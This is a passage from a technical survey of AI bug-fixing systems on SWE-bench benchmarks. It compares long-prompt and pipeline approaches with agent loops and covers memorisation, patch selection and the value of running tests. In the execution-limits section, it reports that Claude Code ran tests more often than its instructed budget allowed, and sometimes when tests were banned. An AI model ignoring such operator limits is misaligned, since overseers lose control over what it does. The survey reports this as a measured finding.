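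Of the two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better with the long prompt than in the loop, a retained share of 109%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept only 84% of its loop score when Gemini chose its files, and 78% in Agentless. One likely reason for the difference is that scaffolds suit some models better than others. Agentless scored only 11% with Gemini 1.5 Pro until the researchers fixed how it parsed the model's replies, which nearly tripled the score. CodeAct's 18.8% with the same model may reflect a similar mismatch. CodeAct's other two scores come from published results rather than the researchers' own runs, so small differences in the table are hard to interpret.

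The headline scores for the long prompt also come from eight attempts at each task, with a selector choosing one patch by running tests and taking a majority vote. At least one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's eight patches was correct in 60.2% of tasks, so the selector missed a correct patch in about one of every eleven tasks.

A random sample of 100 tasks on which the researchers did no validation comes closer to giving a bounded answer. With DirectSolve, Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved 51% of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro 32%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 24% and the open-weight model MiniMax-Text-01 15%. The margin of error on the highest figure is about ten points either way. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro evidently did not owe its headline score mainly to the selector, and it did not need a step-by-step search on these tasks.

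Gemini 1.5 Pro probably needed chain-of-thought reasoning. When the researchers removed the instructions for it from the prompt, the model's score on the 100 tasks fell from 32% to 9%. The share of tasks with at least one correct patch in eight fell from 50% to 16%, so a few more attempts would not have recovered most of the lost tasks. Other changes had smaller effects. The model resolved 28% of tasks without copying out the relevant code and 27% with comments left in the code, differences that could be chance in a sample this small. Placing the relevant files early may also have helped. In prompts of a million tokens, the model resolved 32% of tasks with those files at the front and 26% with them at the end.

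The search clearly saved money. A CodeAct run averaged about 78,000 tokens, a small part of most codebases, and cost $0.87 per task. The long prompt cost $2.60, although storing the processed codebase between questions would reduce the cost of later questions to about $0.73. Agentless cost $0.25.

### Zero out of a hundred

A later experiment seems to contradict these results. Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, ran GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The model resolved 31% in mini-SWE-agent, a simple loop in which it works only through shell commands. It resolved none when the researchers gave it 64,000-token prompts containing every file the reference patch edits, padded with other code, and asked for a patch.

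GPT-5-nano is the only model they tested both ways. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a small open-weight model, resolved 7% of tasks from the long prompts, but they ran the loop only with other models.

GPT-5-nano repaired 31 of these bugs in the loop, so a lack of coding skill can't explain its drop, but difficulty with long prompts might. Full conversations in the loop generally stayed below 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, and failed ones tended to be longer than successful ones. Raju and colleagues conclude that the loop works by cutting a task into steps with short contexts. They acknowledge that the causation could run the other way, because harder bugs may lead to longer conversations.

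Length alone can't be the explanation either, because Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved half of its tasks from prompts up to fifteen times as long. But longer prompts do lower many models' performance. *LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) introduced LongSWE-Bench, which contains 100 bug-fixing tasks at each of six prompt lengths. Every prompt includes the files that need editing, and random files from the same codebase fill the remaining space. The table shows the percentage of bugs that some of the models fixed.

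| Model | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29 | 19 | 15 | 3 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23 | 25 | 22 | 24 | 12 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 6 | 5 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate fell by more than half as the prompt grew from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed about the same over that range and declined only beyond it. A model's advertised context window is therefore a poor guide to how much code it can use.

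GPT-4.1 repaired almost no bugs, and at 32,000 tokens it repaired far fewer than its predecessor, GPT-4o. Yet on the other half of the benchmark, multiple-choice questions about codebases, it answered 72% to 80% correctly at every length, so it could evidently find things in a long prompt. Rando and colleagues suggest that newer models are becoming more specialised, but trouble with the required patch format would produce the same pattern.

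Both LongSWE-Bench and the experiment with GPT-5-nano required a standard patch file. Each block of changes in such a file starts with a header such as `@@ -159,26 +159,37 @@`, meaning that 26 lines starting at line 159 become 37 lines. A model that writes the patch in one go has to get the line numbers and counts right. If it miscounts, the patching program can reject a good repair. Raju and colleagues found many wrong line numbers in the headers, as well as patches to files that did not exist. Jiang and colleagues avoided the counting by having the model quote the old lines and write their replacements. In a loop, the model can edit the file directly, let a program create the patch, and see the error if an edit fails.

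Gemini 2.5 Pro's results suggest how much such details can matter. It repaired 7% of the bugs in LongSWE-Bench from prompts of a million tokens, but 51% of Jiang and colleagues' sample from prompts of up to the same length. Both sets of prompts almost always included the right files. The tasks differed, however, and the format was not the only other difference. Jiang and colleagues put the likeliest files first and asked for relevant code and reasoning before the patch, whereas the LongSWE-Bench prompt asks only for a patch file. Gemini 1.5 Pro's 9% without chain-of-thought instructions is already close to its 1% to 6% on LongSWE-Bench.

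GPT-5-nano's score of zero therefore probably resulted from the combination of a small model, a long prompt and a strict format. Repeating the test with quoted lines instead of line numbers would show how many of the 31 lost repairs were due to line-number errors.

### Memorised codebases

Jiang and colleagues' file ranking may have benefited from memorisation, because the model saw only file names and the issue. Django is a popular web framework whose code is widely available online, so a model could rank its files partly from memory. On a company's private code, it would have to rely on the names and the issue, and recall might be well below 98.8%.

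In 2023 there was little sign that models were relying on memory of the benchmark. Claude 2's oracle score was 4.9% on tasks from before 2023 and 4.2% on newer ones. But *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes later work by Liang and colleagues, who found that models such as OpenAI's o3-mini could repair most SWE-bench issues but did worse on issues from outside the benchmark. It also describes a check of 251 patches from SWE-agent with GPT-4. In about a third of these cases, the issue text already contained the complete solution, so the system hardly needed memory or search to know what to change.

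OpenAI tested directly for memorisation before it abandoned SWE-bench Verified. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, varying the approach to draw out details. All three could reproduce the original patch or exact details of the issue for some tasks. Gemini produced both the description and the patch for one Django task from its identification number alone.

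OpenAI also dropped the benchmark because of its faulty tests, which make it more useful for a model to remember the repair. The tests for one task import a function, `get_annotation`, that the developers created in their repair and that the issue never mentions. An agent can't find that name by searching the old code, but a model that remembers the repair can supply it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its chain of thought for one of them, the model mentioned that Django had added a certain parameter around version 4.1, and the hidden tests required that parameter. After auditing SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of that benchmark too.

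Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured how much familiarity helps an agent. They first showed models SWE-bench Verified issues piece by piece, without the code, and recorded when a model supplied details it hadn't been shown. Every model showed clear signs of having seen more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the actual patch or tests for more than 18% of them.

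The researchers then disguised the codebases by renaming files, classes and functions, reordering definitions within files, and rewriting code near the bug without changing what it does. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the issues but kept the bugs and tests the same. All models worked in mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | Resolved, original code | Resolved, disguised code | Actions per task, original | Actions per task, disguised |
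|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 20 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 46 | 100 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage) | 56.7% | 42.3% | 51 | 92 |

Most of the drop came from the new names, which on their own lowered the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the issues lowered scores by at most 2 points. For the two models whose behaviour the researchers analysed in detail, over 80% of the additional actions went into exploring the code. On one Django task, an agent took 37 actions with the original code and 217 with the disguised version, and submitted the same patch both times.

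The new names could also be harder for a model with no memory of the project, since the name `LedgerSuite` is less clearly about database queries than `QuerySet` is. To check this, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release. It resolved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise, which supports memory as the explanation for the loss on SWE-bench Verified. But a proportional loss here would have been only four or five tasks, so chance could have hidden it.

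These results fit the suspicion that memorised tasks hide some of the loop's value. DeepSeek-v4-Flash more than doubled its actions and lost only 6 points, whereas GPT-5.4-mini explored much less and lost 11. A long prompt containing all the code might also make up for lost familiarity. Running DirectSolve on the disguised codebases would be a good test.

### How much of the needed code agents find

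*ContextBench* (2026) compares a pipeline against several loops on harder tasks in eight programming languages. Experts worked back from each reference patch and marked the code needed to understand and write it. GPT-5 then wrote several patches using only the marked code, and the annotators accepted the selection as sufficient if one passed the tests. On those tasks, a model can therefore succeed without searching once people have picked out the right code.

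The table shows GPT-5's results in five scaffolds on 500 of the tasks. The middle column gives the average share of the marked classes and functions that the system retrieved.

| Scaffold | Needed classes and functions retrieved | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Agentless (fixed pipeline) | 33% | 45.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent (loop) | 65% | 47.2% |
| SWE-agent (loop) | 63% | 49.0% |
| OpenHands (loop) | 51% | 49.0% |
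| Prometheus (loop) | 65% | 51.2% |

Agentless retrieved about half as much of the needed code as the best loops, but its resolve rate was 88% to 96% of theirs. Some of the code marked as needed was probably helpful but not essential. The loops also differed little from one another. Prometheus, which builds a graph of the whole codebase, retrieved no more of the needed code than plain shell commands did, although it resolved 20 more tasks.

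Agents also often opened relevant code but left it out of the context they used for the final patch. *ContextBench* measures this loss at 0.18 for GPT-5 and 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.44 for the open-weight Devstral 2. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also resolved more tasks in mini-SWE-agent (47.2% and 53.0%) than Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 (36.4% and 40.2%). A longer search therefore helps little if the model then leaves out the code it found. Devstral 2 made 22 retrievals per task, almost four times as many as GPT-5, but resolved fewer tasks.

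### Which information helps agents most

*ORACLE-SWE* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave SWE-agent correct information from the benchmarks' reference patches and tests at the start of a task. The agent could still explore, run code and revise for up to 120 steps. The results below cover 1,243 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark of more recent issues.

| Information supplied | Bug fixes resolved | New features resolved |
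|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 13.3% |
| Existing tests that must still pass | 29.2% | 15.6% |
| Lines that the reference patch edits | 37.1% | 21.6% |
| Functions that the patch should call | 37.7% | 21.2% |
| Chain of function calls leading to the fault | 39.8% | 22.6% |
| Tests that check the repair | 67.3% | 59.5% |

Knowing exactly where to edit, as an agent would after a perfect search, raised success on bug fixes by 14 points and halved the number of files the agent read, from eight to four. The gain in success isn't larger partly because agents already find many of the right places. When the researchers asked agents to name the places to edit, the agents found 75% of the right files but only 48% of the right lines.

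Giving the agent the tests that check the repair added 44 points, three times as much. The benchmark uses these hidden tests for scoring, so the agent learned exactly what the repair had to do, including requirements that the issue left out. When Li and colleagues replaced the test code with a plain-language description of the required behaviour, the benefit shrank by only 4%. Much of what the agents lacked was therefore a precise statement of the task. A person could just as easily put such a statement into the prompt for a bounded answer, although the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain from it without a loop.

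In practice, agents don't have the scorer's tests, so the researchers had a stronger model work out each kind of information and pass it to a weaker model for the repair. Tests still helped most, raising the weaker model's score by 19 to 28 points, compared with 6 to 12 for edit locations. Most of this gain came from the stronger model's ability, since a weak model that prepared its own information gained at most 4 points. Only about a fifth of the tests that agents wrote reproduced the problem fully, and more than half missed some cases.

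Knowing where to edit helps more once the agent knows what the repair has to achieve. On the Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5 resolved 29.1% with the edit locations and the existing tests. It resolved 56.8% with the existing tests and the tests for the repair, and 80.0% with the edit locations and the tests for the repair. With all five kinds of information, every combination of model and benchmark that the researchers tried reached at least 97%. The agent then had little left to discover, because it knew which lines to change, which functions to call and which tests to pass. It could have learned only part of this by reading the old code, whether in one prompt or in many steps. The researchers had to run the programs to record the chains of function calls, and some of the scorer's requirements appeared in neither the issue nor the code.

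## Fixed pipelines that generate several patches and select one

A fixed pipeline can run tests without an agent loop, but it uses the results to choose among finished patches, whereas an agent can use them to write a better patch.

### How Agentless works

In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked whether software repair needed autonomous agents. They argued that the agents of the time often misused their tools, could take 30 or 40 turns on one issue, and let an early mistake affect every later decision. The Agentless pipeline instead prompts the model with a series of narrow questions.

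The search for the right code has three stages. First, the program prints the project's folders and file names as an indented tree, and the model lists the files that probably need editing. Because it is hard to tell from file names what the files contain, the model also rules out irrelevant folders, and a separate search tool compares the remaining code with the issue. The program merges the search results with the model's list and keeps three files. In the second stage, the model sees the headers of each file's classes and functions, without the code inside them, and chooses which parts to read. In the third, it reads those parts in full and names the places to edit. The program runs this last stage four times and keeps all four answers, since they may differ.

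For each of the four answers, the program extracts the chosen code with ten lines on either side and requests ten patches, for a total of 40. One of the ten is the model's most likely reply, and the others involve some randomness. Each patch contains the old lines and their replacement.

The codebase has no test for a newly reported bug, so the model writes 40 versions of a reproduction test, a script that should print "Issue reproduced" on the faulty code and "Issue resolved" after a correct repair. The program runs all 40 on the original code, discards those that don't reproduce the issue, and keeps the most common of the rest. It also runs the project's existing tests and discards any that fail, along with any that the model thinks a correct repair might have to change. The rest become regression tests, which check that a patch hasn't broken anything.

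The program keeps the patches with the fewest regression failures and, among them, those that pass the reproduction test. If none passes, it ignores that test. It then selects a patch by majority vote, treating patches as identical if they differ only in spacing or comments.

| Stage | What the model decides | What the program decides |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the code | Which files, functions and lines look relevant | The order of the searches and the number of files and answers to keep |
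| Writing patches | What each patch changes | How many patches to request and which code to show |
| Testing | What the reproduction tests check and which existing tests to leave out | When to run the tests and which reproduction test to keep |
| Selecting | Nothing | Which patch to submit |

With GPT-4o, Agentless resolved 96 of the 300 tasks (32%) in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, at $0.70 per task. The SWE-agent loop resolved 55 with the same model, cost $2.53 per task and used six times as many tokens. Eight closed-source systems scored higher than Agentless, the best at 43%, but several of their developers did not disclose which models they used.

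### Errors the pipeline cannot undo

Each stage of the search can lose the right code. In 82% of tasks, the three chosen files contained the places that the developers had edited. This fell to 58% after the model picked classes and functions, and to 51% after it picked the exact places to edit. The four answers together covered 56%. In exchange, the code the model had to consider fell from about 3,400 lines to about 190 for a single answer. A correct repair can sometimes go elsewhere, so these figures don't strictly limit how many tasks the model can solve, but the model cannot get more code once it starts writing patches.

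*PatchPilot* (2025), which presents another repair system, points out that Agentless can't refine its diagnosis, patches or reproduction tests when the candidate patches fail tests. Even if all 40 patches break an existing test, Agentless still submits one of them.

An agent has the clearest advantage when the issue gives no hint of where the fault is. On such issues, Agentless fell behind the closed-source agents, but it did about as well as they did when the issue named the location or contained useful keywords. Xia and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' more complex search tools.

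A fixed sequence also depends on its designer's assumptions about the tasks. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024) tests systems on visual software written in JavaScript instead of on Python projects. Agentless resolved 3.9% of these tasks on average, compared with 5.5% for a simple method that retrieves files and requests a patch. SWE-agent's versions averaged 11.5%. The original Agentless parses code with Python's own tools, so its low score may partly reflect the difficulty of adapting it to JavaScript.

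### Kimi-Dev's bug fixer and test writer

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, trained a model of the same name specifically for this kind of pipeline. The model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network. It works both as BugFixer, which finds the faulty files and writes a patch, and as TestWriter, which finds the relevant test files and adds tests that reproduce the bug.

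Its training began with about 150 billion tokens of code changes and synthetic examples, followed by examples of long reasoning from another model. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, BugFixer was rewarded when its patch passed the tests that came with the real repair, and TestWriter was rewarded when its test failed on the faulty code and passed after the real repair. Such training is simpler in a pipeline than in a loop because each reply can be checked on its own. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of smaller models, takes a similar approach. Its version of Agentless searches only for files, so the model can use more of its reasoning on the repair.

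To solve a task, Kimi-Dev writes 40 patches and 40 test files. Unlike Agentless, it searches for the faulty files anew for each patch, so one bad search doesn't spoil the whole set. The program discards any test file in which nothing fails on the original code. It runs each remaining file with and without each patch, then gives patch i the score

S_i = Σ_j FP(i,j) / Σ_j F(j) + Σ_j PP(i,j) / Σ_j P(j)

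Here F(j) is the number of tests in file j that fail on the original code, and FP(i,j) is how many of them pass with patch i. P(j) is the number that pass on the original code, and PP(i,j) is how many of them still pass with patch i. The first fraction measures how much of the bug the patch repairs, and the second measures how much existing behaviour it preserves. The maximum score is 2. The patch with the highest score becomes the answer.

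Suppose the model has written three patches and two test files for the online shop. The first file contains three existing tests and a new test that calls `average_price` on an empty basket. The second contains two existing tests, one of which counts giveaways, and a new test that opens the shop's page with an empty basket. On the original code, both new tests fail and all five existing tests pass. For an empty basket, patch A returns 0, patch B returns `None`, and patch C still crashes because it only checks for a missing basket.

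| Patch | New tests passed | Existing tests still passed | Score | Score if one new test wrongly demands 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 2 | 4 of 5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| B | 2 of 2 | 5 of 5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| C | 0 of 2 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With good tests, the program selects patch B, the correct one. In the last column, the test writer wrongly assumes that an empty basket has an average price of 0. That test also fails on the original code, so the program keeps it and selects patch A. With 40 test files, one wrong assumption has little effect unless the model repeats it in most of them. Agentless would have rejected patch A because it checks regression failures before the reproduction test, but it could then have chosen between B and C only by counting copies.

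On SWE-bench Verified, Kimi-Dev resolved 48.0% of tasks with one patch and one test file, and 60.4% with 40 of each. Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 5,016 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in SWE-agent. The fine-tuned model resolved 48.6% in SWE-agent with a single attempt of up to 100 turns.

The 60.4% and 48.6% scores do not show that the pipeline is better than the loop, because the pipeline could choose from 40 patches while the agent had one attempt. The model was also fine-tuned between the two measurements. It had much less training for the loop, because it was trained on recorded runs but received no reinforcement learning on complete runs of its own.

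The 48.0% is a closer match for the agent's score. The selector had only one patch to choose from, so this is effectively the score of a single untested patch. It gives a retained share of 99%, although the difference in training probably still favours the pipeline.

In another analysis of the adapted model's runs, Yang and colleagues checked each patch as it stood after the agent had finished its first repair but before it reran its test. Over three runs of the benchmark, 605 of 1,500 attempts were already correct at that point, compared with 718 at the end. By this measure, 84% of the final successes did not depend on revising the patch. However, the agent had itself explored the code and was instructed to reproduce the error before editing, so these first patches were not bounded answers.

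### The same models in pipelines and loops

*Beyond Outcomes* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compiles results for 12 older models, each in three scaffolds, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Agentless scored higher than the OpenHands loop with GPT-4o (36.2% against 25.6%), DeepSeek V3 (41.0% against 27.8%) and DeepSeek R1 (42.2% against 26.0%). With OpenAI's o1, it scored three times as high (48.2% against 16.0%). Agentless tested its patches in these runs, so its scores include the benefit of selecting among them. Still, the size of the gap with o1 suggests that the model worked badly with the OpenHands loop.

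Scores for the same pipeline vary between sources. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 42.4% in Guo and colleagues' data and 50.8% in a list by Yang and colleagues, for runs with 40 patches and 40 tests. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffold design, warns that published results often differ in model version, reasoning settings and number of retries. A gap of a few points between a pipeline score from one source and a loop score from another is therefore weak evidence that either design is better.

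*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI's technical report on a larger model, lists both kinds of score for six models. The pipeline score is for a single Agentless patch without tests, and the loop score is for a single attempt with a command line and an editor. All models ran with extended reasoning off, except possibly for the Claude loop scores, which the report takes from Anthropic's publications.

| Model | One untested patch | One attempt in a loop | Retained share |
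|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 51.8% | 65.8% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.2% | 72.7% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 53.0% | 72.5% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.8% | 54.6% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 36.6% | 38.8% | 94% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39.4% | 34.4% | 115% |

The four models with the best loop scores retained 69% to 79% of those scores in the pipeline, while the two weakest agents lost little or improved. A high retained share can therefore reflect poor agent skills. DeepSeek-V3-0324 retained 94% of its loop score, but that score is far below what Kimi K2 achieves with a single patch. The pipeline scores are also weak evidence about reasoning models, which could use a long chain of thought to work through a repair before writing it.

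*Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) provides the cleanest recent comparison. It tested three open-weight models, small enough for a company to host itself, in six scaffolds on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All runs used the same hardware, and each model kept the same settings across scaffolds. Agentless kept its search stages but wrote only one patch and ran no tests. AutoCodeRover falls between a pipeline and a loop, because the model chooses its searches while the program controls the order of the phases. The upper part of the table shows the number of tasks resolved.

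| Scaffold | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GLM-4.7-Flash | Devstral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode (loop) | 61 | 51 | 44 |
| OpenHands (loop) | 63 | 42 | 54 |
| mini-SWE-agent (loop) | 57 | 49 | 22 |
| SWE-agent (loop) | 22 | 51 | 31 |
| AutoCodeRover | 19 | 28 | 27 |
| Agentless, one untested patch | 39 | 23 | 17 |
| Agentless's share of the best loop's score | 62% | 45% | 31% |
| Agentless's share of the four loops' average | 77% | 48% | 45% |

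The pipeline solved between a third and two-thirds fewer tasks than each model's best loop. This comparison favours loops because the best of the four was chosen after seeing the results. Each scaffold had only one attempt per task, so a few of the best loop's successes may be due to luck. The average of the four loops avoids this bias but includes some poor matches between model and scaffold. A developer who tries several loops before choosing one should come closer to the best result than to the average.

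With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the pipeline resolved 39 tasks and SWE-agent resolved 22. AI reviewers who examined the records of the failed runs attributed 95% of SWE-agent's failures with this model to stalling, repeating useless actions or running out of budget. The pipeline makes about four model calls and stops, so it has little opportunity to fail in these ways. The scaffolds also had different time and step limits, which may have affected the result. Qwen3-Coder-Next resolved around 60 tasks in each of the other three loops, so its low score in SWE-agent does not reflect a general weakness at working in steps.

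Devstral-Small shows the effect of familiarity with a particular agent loop. Its developers worked with the maintainers of OpenHands, and the model resolved 54 tasks there, compared with 22 in mini-SWE-agent and 17 in the pipeline. The pipeline therefore retained 31% of the model's OpenHands result, but would have retained 77% if mini-SWE-agent were the baseline.

These figures are for a pipeline without the testing and selection that made the original Agentless competitive. Going from one patch to 40 with tests raised Kimi-Dev's score by about a quarter. The same proportional gain would take Qwen3-Coder-Next from 39 tasks to about 49, still well short of 63. That estimate may be too high, since Kimi-Dev was specially trained to write tests.

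### How far sampling can replace revision

A majority vote can reject a correct patch even when the model writes it often. Suppose that, on one task, each patch has a 30% chance of being correct and a 40% chance of containing the same plausible mistake, while the remaining patches all differ. At least one of 40 patches is then almost certain to be correct, but a majority vote will probably choose the mistake, because it appears about 16 times and the correct patch about 12 times. Generating more patches makes the mistake even more likely to win, because it is the model's most common answer. A single test that exposes the mistake would solve the problem by removing those patches before the vote.

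Agentless, too, sometimes writes a correct patch but doesn't choose it. The table shows how many SWE-bench Lite tasks it resolved with different ways of selecting from its 40 patches per task.

| Selection method | Tasks resolved, of 300 |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 77 |
| Regression tests, then majority vote | 81 |
| Regression and reproduction tests, then majority vote | 96 |
| Perfect selector (at least one patch correct) | 126 |

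The full selector thus missed a correct patch in 30 tasks. Most of its advantage over voting came from the reproduction tests, even though many of them were wrong. The program accepted a reproduction test for 213 tasks, but only 94 of these tests confirmed that the developers' own repair had resolved the issue, partly because some issues don't specify exactly what the repaired program should do. The regression tests were less of a problem. When Xia and colleagues used the benchmark's own list of them, the total rose only from 96 to 98. The agents in *ORACLE-SWE* likewise gained most from accurate tests of the repair.

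Generating more patches brings diminishing returns with this selector. Agentless already resolved 80 tasks with one patch for each of the four sets of edit locations. The number of resolved tasks levelled off at around 40 patches, because a correct patch that first appears late is rarely repeated often enough to change the vote.

Kimi-Dev had a better test writer. Using three test files to select from three patches gave better results than a majority vote over 40 patches. A single patch was correct in 48.0% of tasks, the patch selected from 40 was correct in 60.4%, and at least one of 30 patches was correct in 73.8%. The selector therefore achieved at most about half of the gain possible with perfect selection.

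Even a perfect selector can't help if every patch is wrong for the same reason, such as code missing from the prompt. Searching for the relevant code again for each patch, as Kimi-Dev does, reduces this risk, and running different scaffolds may too. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-Coder-Next, the six scaffolds between them resolved 79 tasks, 16 more than the best one alone. But six attempts with the same scaffold might have produced a similar gain, because a task that fails on one attempt can succeed by chance on another.

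Loops also gain from sampling, so giving many attempts only to the pipeline would bias the comparison. Kimi K2's loop score rose from 65.8% to 71.6% when it made several attempts and an internal verifier chose one. Claude Sonnet 4's reported score rose similarly, from 72.7% to 80.2%. With ten loop attempts per task, the adapted Kimi-Dev produced at least one correct patch on 74.0% of tasks, nearly the same share as the pipeline version with 30 attempts. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the loop has more potential.

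Counting attempts doesn't show how many tokens each one uses, though. In Zhao and colleagues' runs with Qwen3-Coder-Next, the OpenHands loop made a median of 119 model calls per task and used 15.6 million tokens for each task it resolved. The Agentless pipeline made four calls and used about 0.1 million tokens. Across all 100 tasks, OpenHands used roughly 980 million tokens and Agentless 4 million. Even 40 complete runs of Agentless would have used well under half as many tokens as OpenHands, leaving plenty for writing tests. The difference in price would be smaller, because much of OpenHands' total is probably reread history, which providers often charge for at a lower rate. With the same token budget as the loop, the pipeline could write far more than one patch, but its score would then depend heavily on the quality of its tests.

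## Running the code and revising the patch

An agent can repeat a cycle that a pipeline such as Agentless lacks: it inspects the code, writes a patch, runs tests and revises.

An agent can run code to reproduce a bug, help locate the fault or check the repair. In the online shop example, reproducing the crash gives the agent a command to rerun later and a traceback. The traceback lists the function calls that led to the crash and ends at the line in `pricing.py` that divides by zero. The failed report test then reveals the flaw in the agent's first patch. But the agent could also have found the faulty division by reading `pricing.py`, and the conflict by reading `report.py`. Running the code is most useful when careful reading would not be enough.

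### Limiting execution inside the loop

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, first examined 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. The agents ran tests 8.8 times per task on average, ranging from 2.0 times for GPT-5.2 in mini-SWE-agent to 18.7 for Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands. Tests passed more often late in an attempt than early. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in OpenHands, for example, the pass rate rose from 42% to 72%. The researchers suggest this is because agents come to understand the problem better and write more targeted tests. But the pass rate would also rise if agents reran a test after writing a correct patch, so it's unclear from these records whether the agents needed to run the tests.

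The researchers therefore restricted execution directly. They had three agents attempt the first 100 tasks of each benchmark under five conditions, for a total of 3,000 attempts. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode with the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. In the strictest condition, the prompt told the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and the researchers did not install the other software that the project needs. Two other conditions allowed one test run and three test runs, respectively. Another allowed any number but reminded the agent that each run has a cost, and the last set no limit. The table shows the percentage of tasks resolved.

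| Agent and benchmark | No execution | Budget of 1 run | Budget of 3 runs | Cost reminder | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex, Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

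Banning execution lowered the two commercial agents' resolve rate by an average of 1.25 percentage points, to about 98% of their unrestricted score. The drop was not statistically significant. Without execution, Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens and took about half as long. Codex used at most 14% fewer tokens, partly because it had run only about three tests per task when execution was allowed, compared with Claude Code's nine. A company that bans execution also doesn't need to maintain a working test environment for every project.

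The middle columns are weak evidence about the value of one or three runs, because the budgets were only instructions. With a budget of one, Claude Code launched about six test runs per task. It also ran tests on some tasks when they were banned, although it got a usable result only about 0.4 times per task, compared with about five with no limit. To check whether these violations mattered, the researchers repeated the Verified tasks with the test commands blocked, and Claude Code resolved 63 tasks instead of 67.

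The experiment rules out a large effect on these tasks but not a small one. The commercial agents made 400 pairs of attempts, one with execution and one without, and the outcomes differed in 37 pairs. In 21 of these, the agent succeeded only with execution, and in 16 only without it. A rough 95% interval calculated from these counts puts the effect of banning execution on the success rate between a gain of about two percentage points and a loss of about four. Lin and colleagues' equivalence test ruled out a difference of more than five points in only one of the six comparisons.

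In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) also found small effects when they changed mini-SWE-agent's instructions about writing tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 normally created new test files on only 2.4% of tasks. When the prompt told it to write some, it did so on almost all tasks but resolved the same number, 359, gaining 27 and losing 27 others. Two models that normally wrote many tests were told not to write any. Kimi K2 Thinking went from 317 resolved tasks to 304 and used half as many input tokens, while DeepSeek v3.2 went from 300 to 291.

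None of these changes was statistically significant, and the agents could still run a project's existing tests or short commands. But both models that had to write fewer tests failed a few more tasks, and so did Claude Code when the researchers blocked its test commands. Running code probably helps on these benchmarks, but by a few points at most.

### Why the test runs changed so few outcomes

The commercial agents rarely needed to run code to find the right file. On tasks they solved with and without execution, they edited at least one correct file more than 95% of the time in both conditions. Claude Code tried to reproduce the bug before editing on 55% of these tasks, but only about half of those runs pointed to the fault. The others produced, for example, test environment errors or uninformative messages. But Lin and colleagues measured only whether agents found the right file. In *ORACLE-SWE*,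 agents had more trouble finding the right lines, and a traceback might help with that.

Most attempts also involved no revision. The commercial agents made a single edit in 54% to 66% of cases, whether or not they could run code. If the first patch is correct, running a test uses extra compute and can only confirm the result.

Many wrong patches passed the agents' checks too. Among tasks that an agent failed both with and without execution, Lin and colleagues looked at those where it had tested its patch. At least one of the agent's own test runs had passed in 81% of these cases for Claude Code and all of them for Codex. One passing run doesn't mean the agent tested its final patch thoroughly, but it can still give false reassurance. An agent that misunderstands the issue can write the same mistake into its patch and its test, so the test passes.

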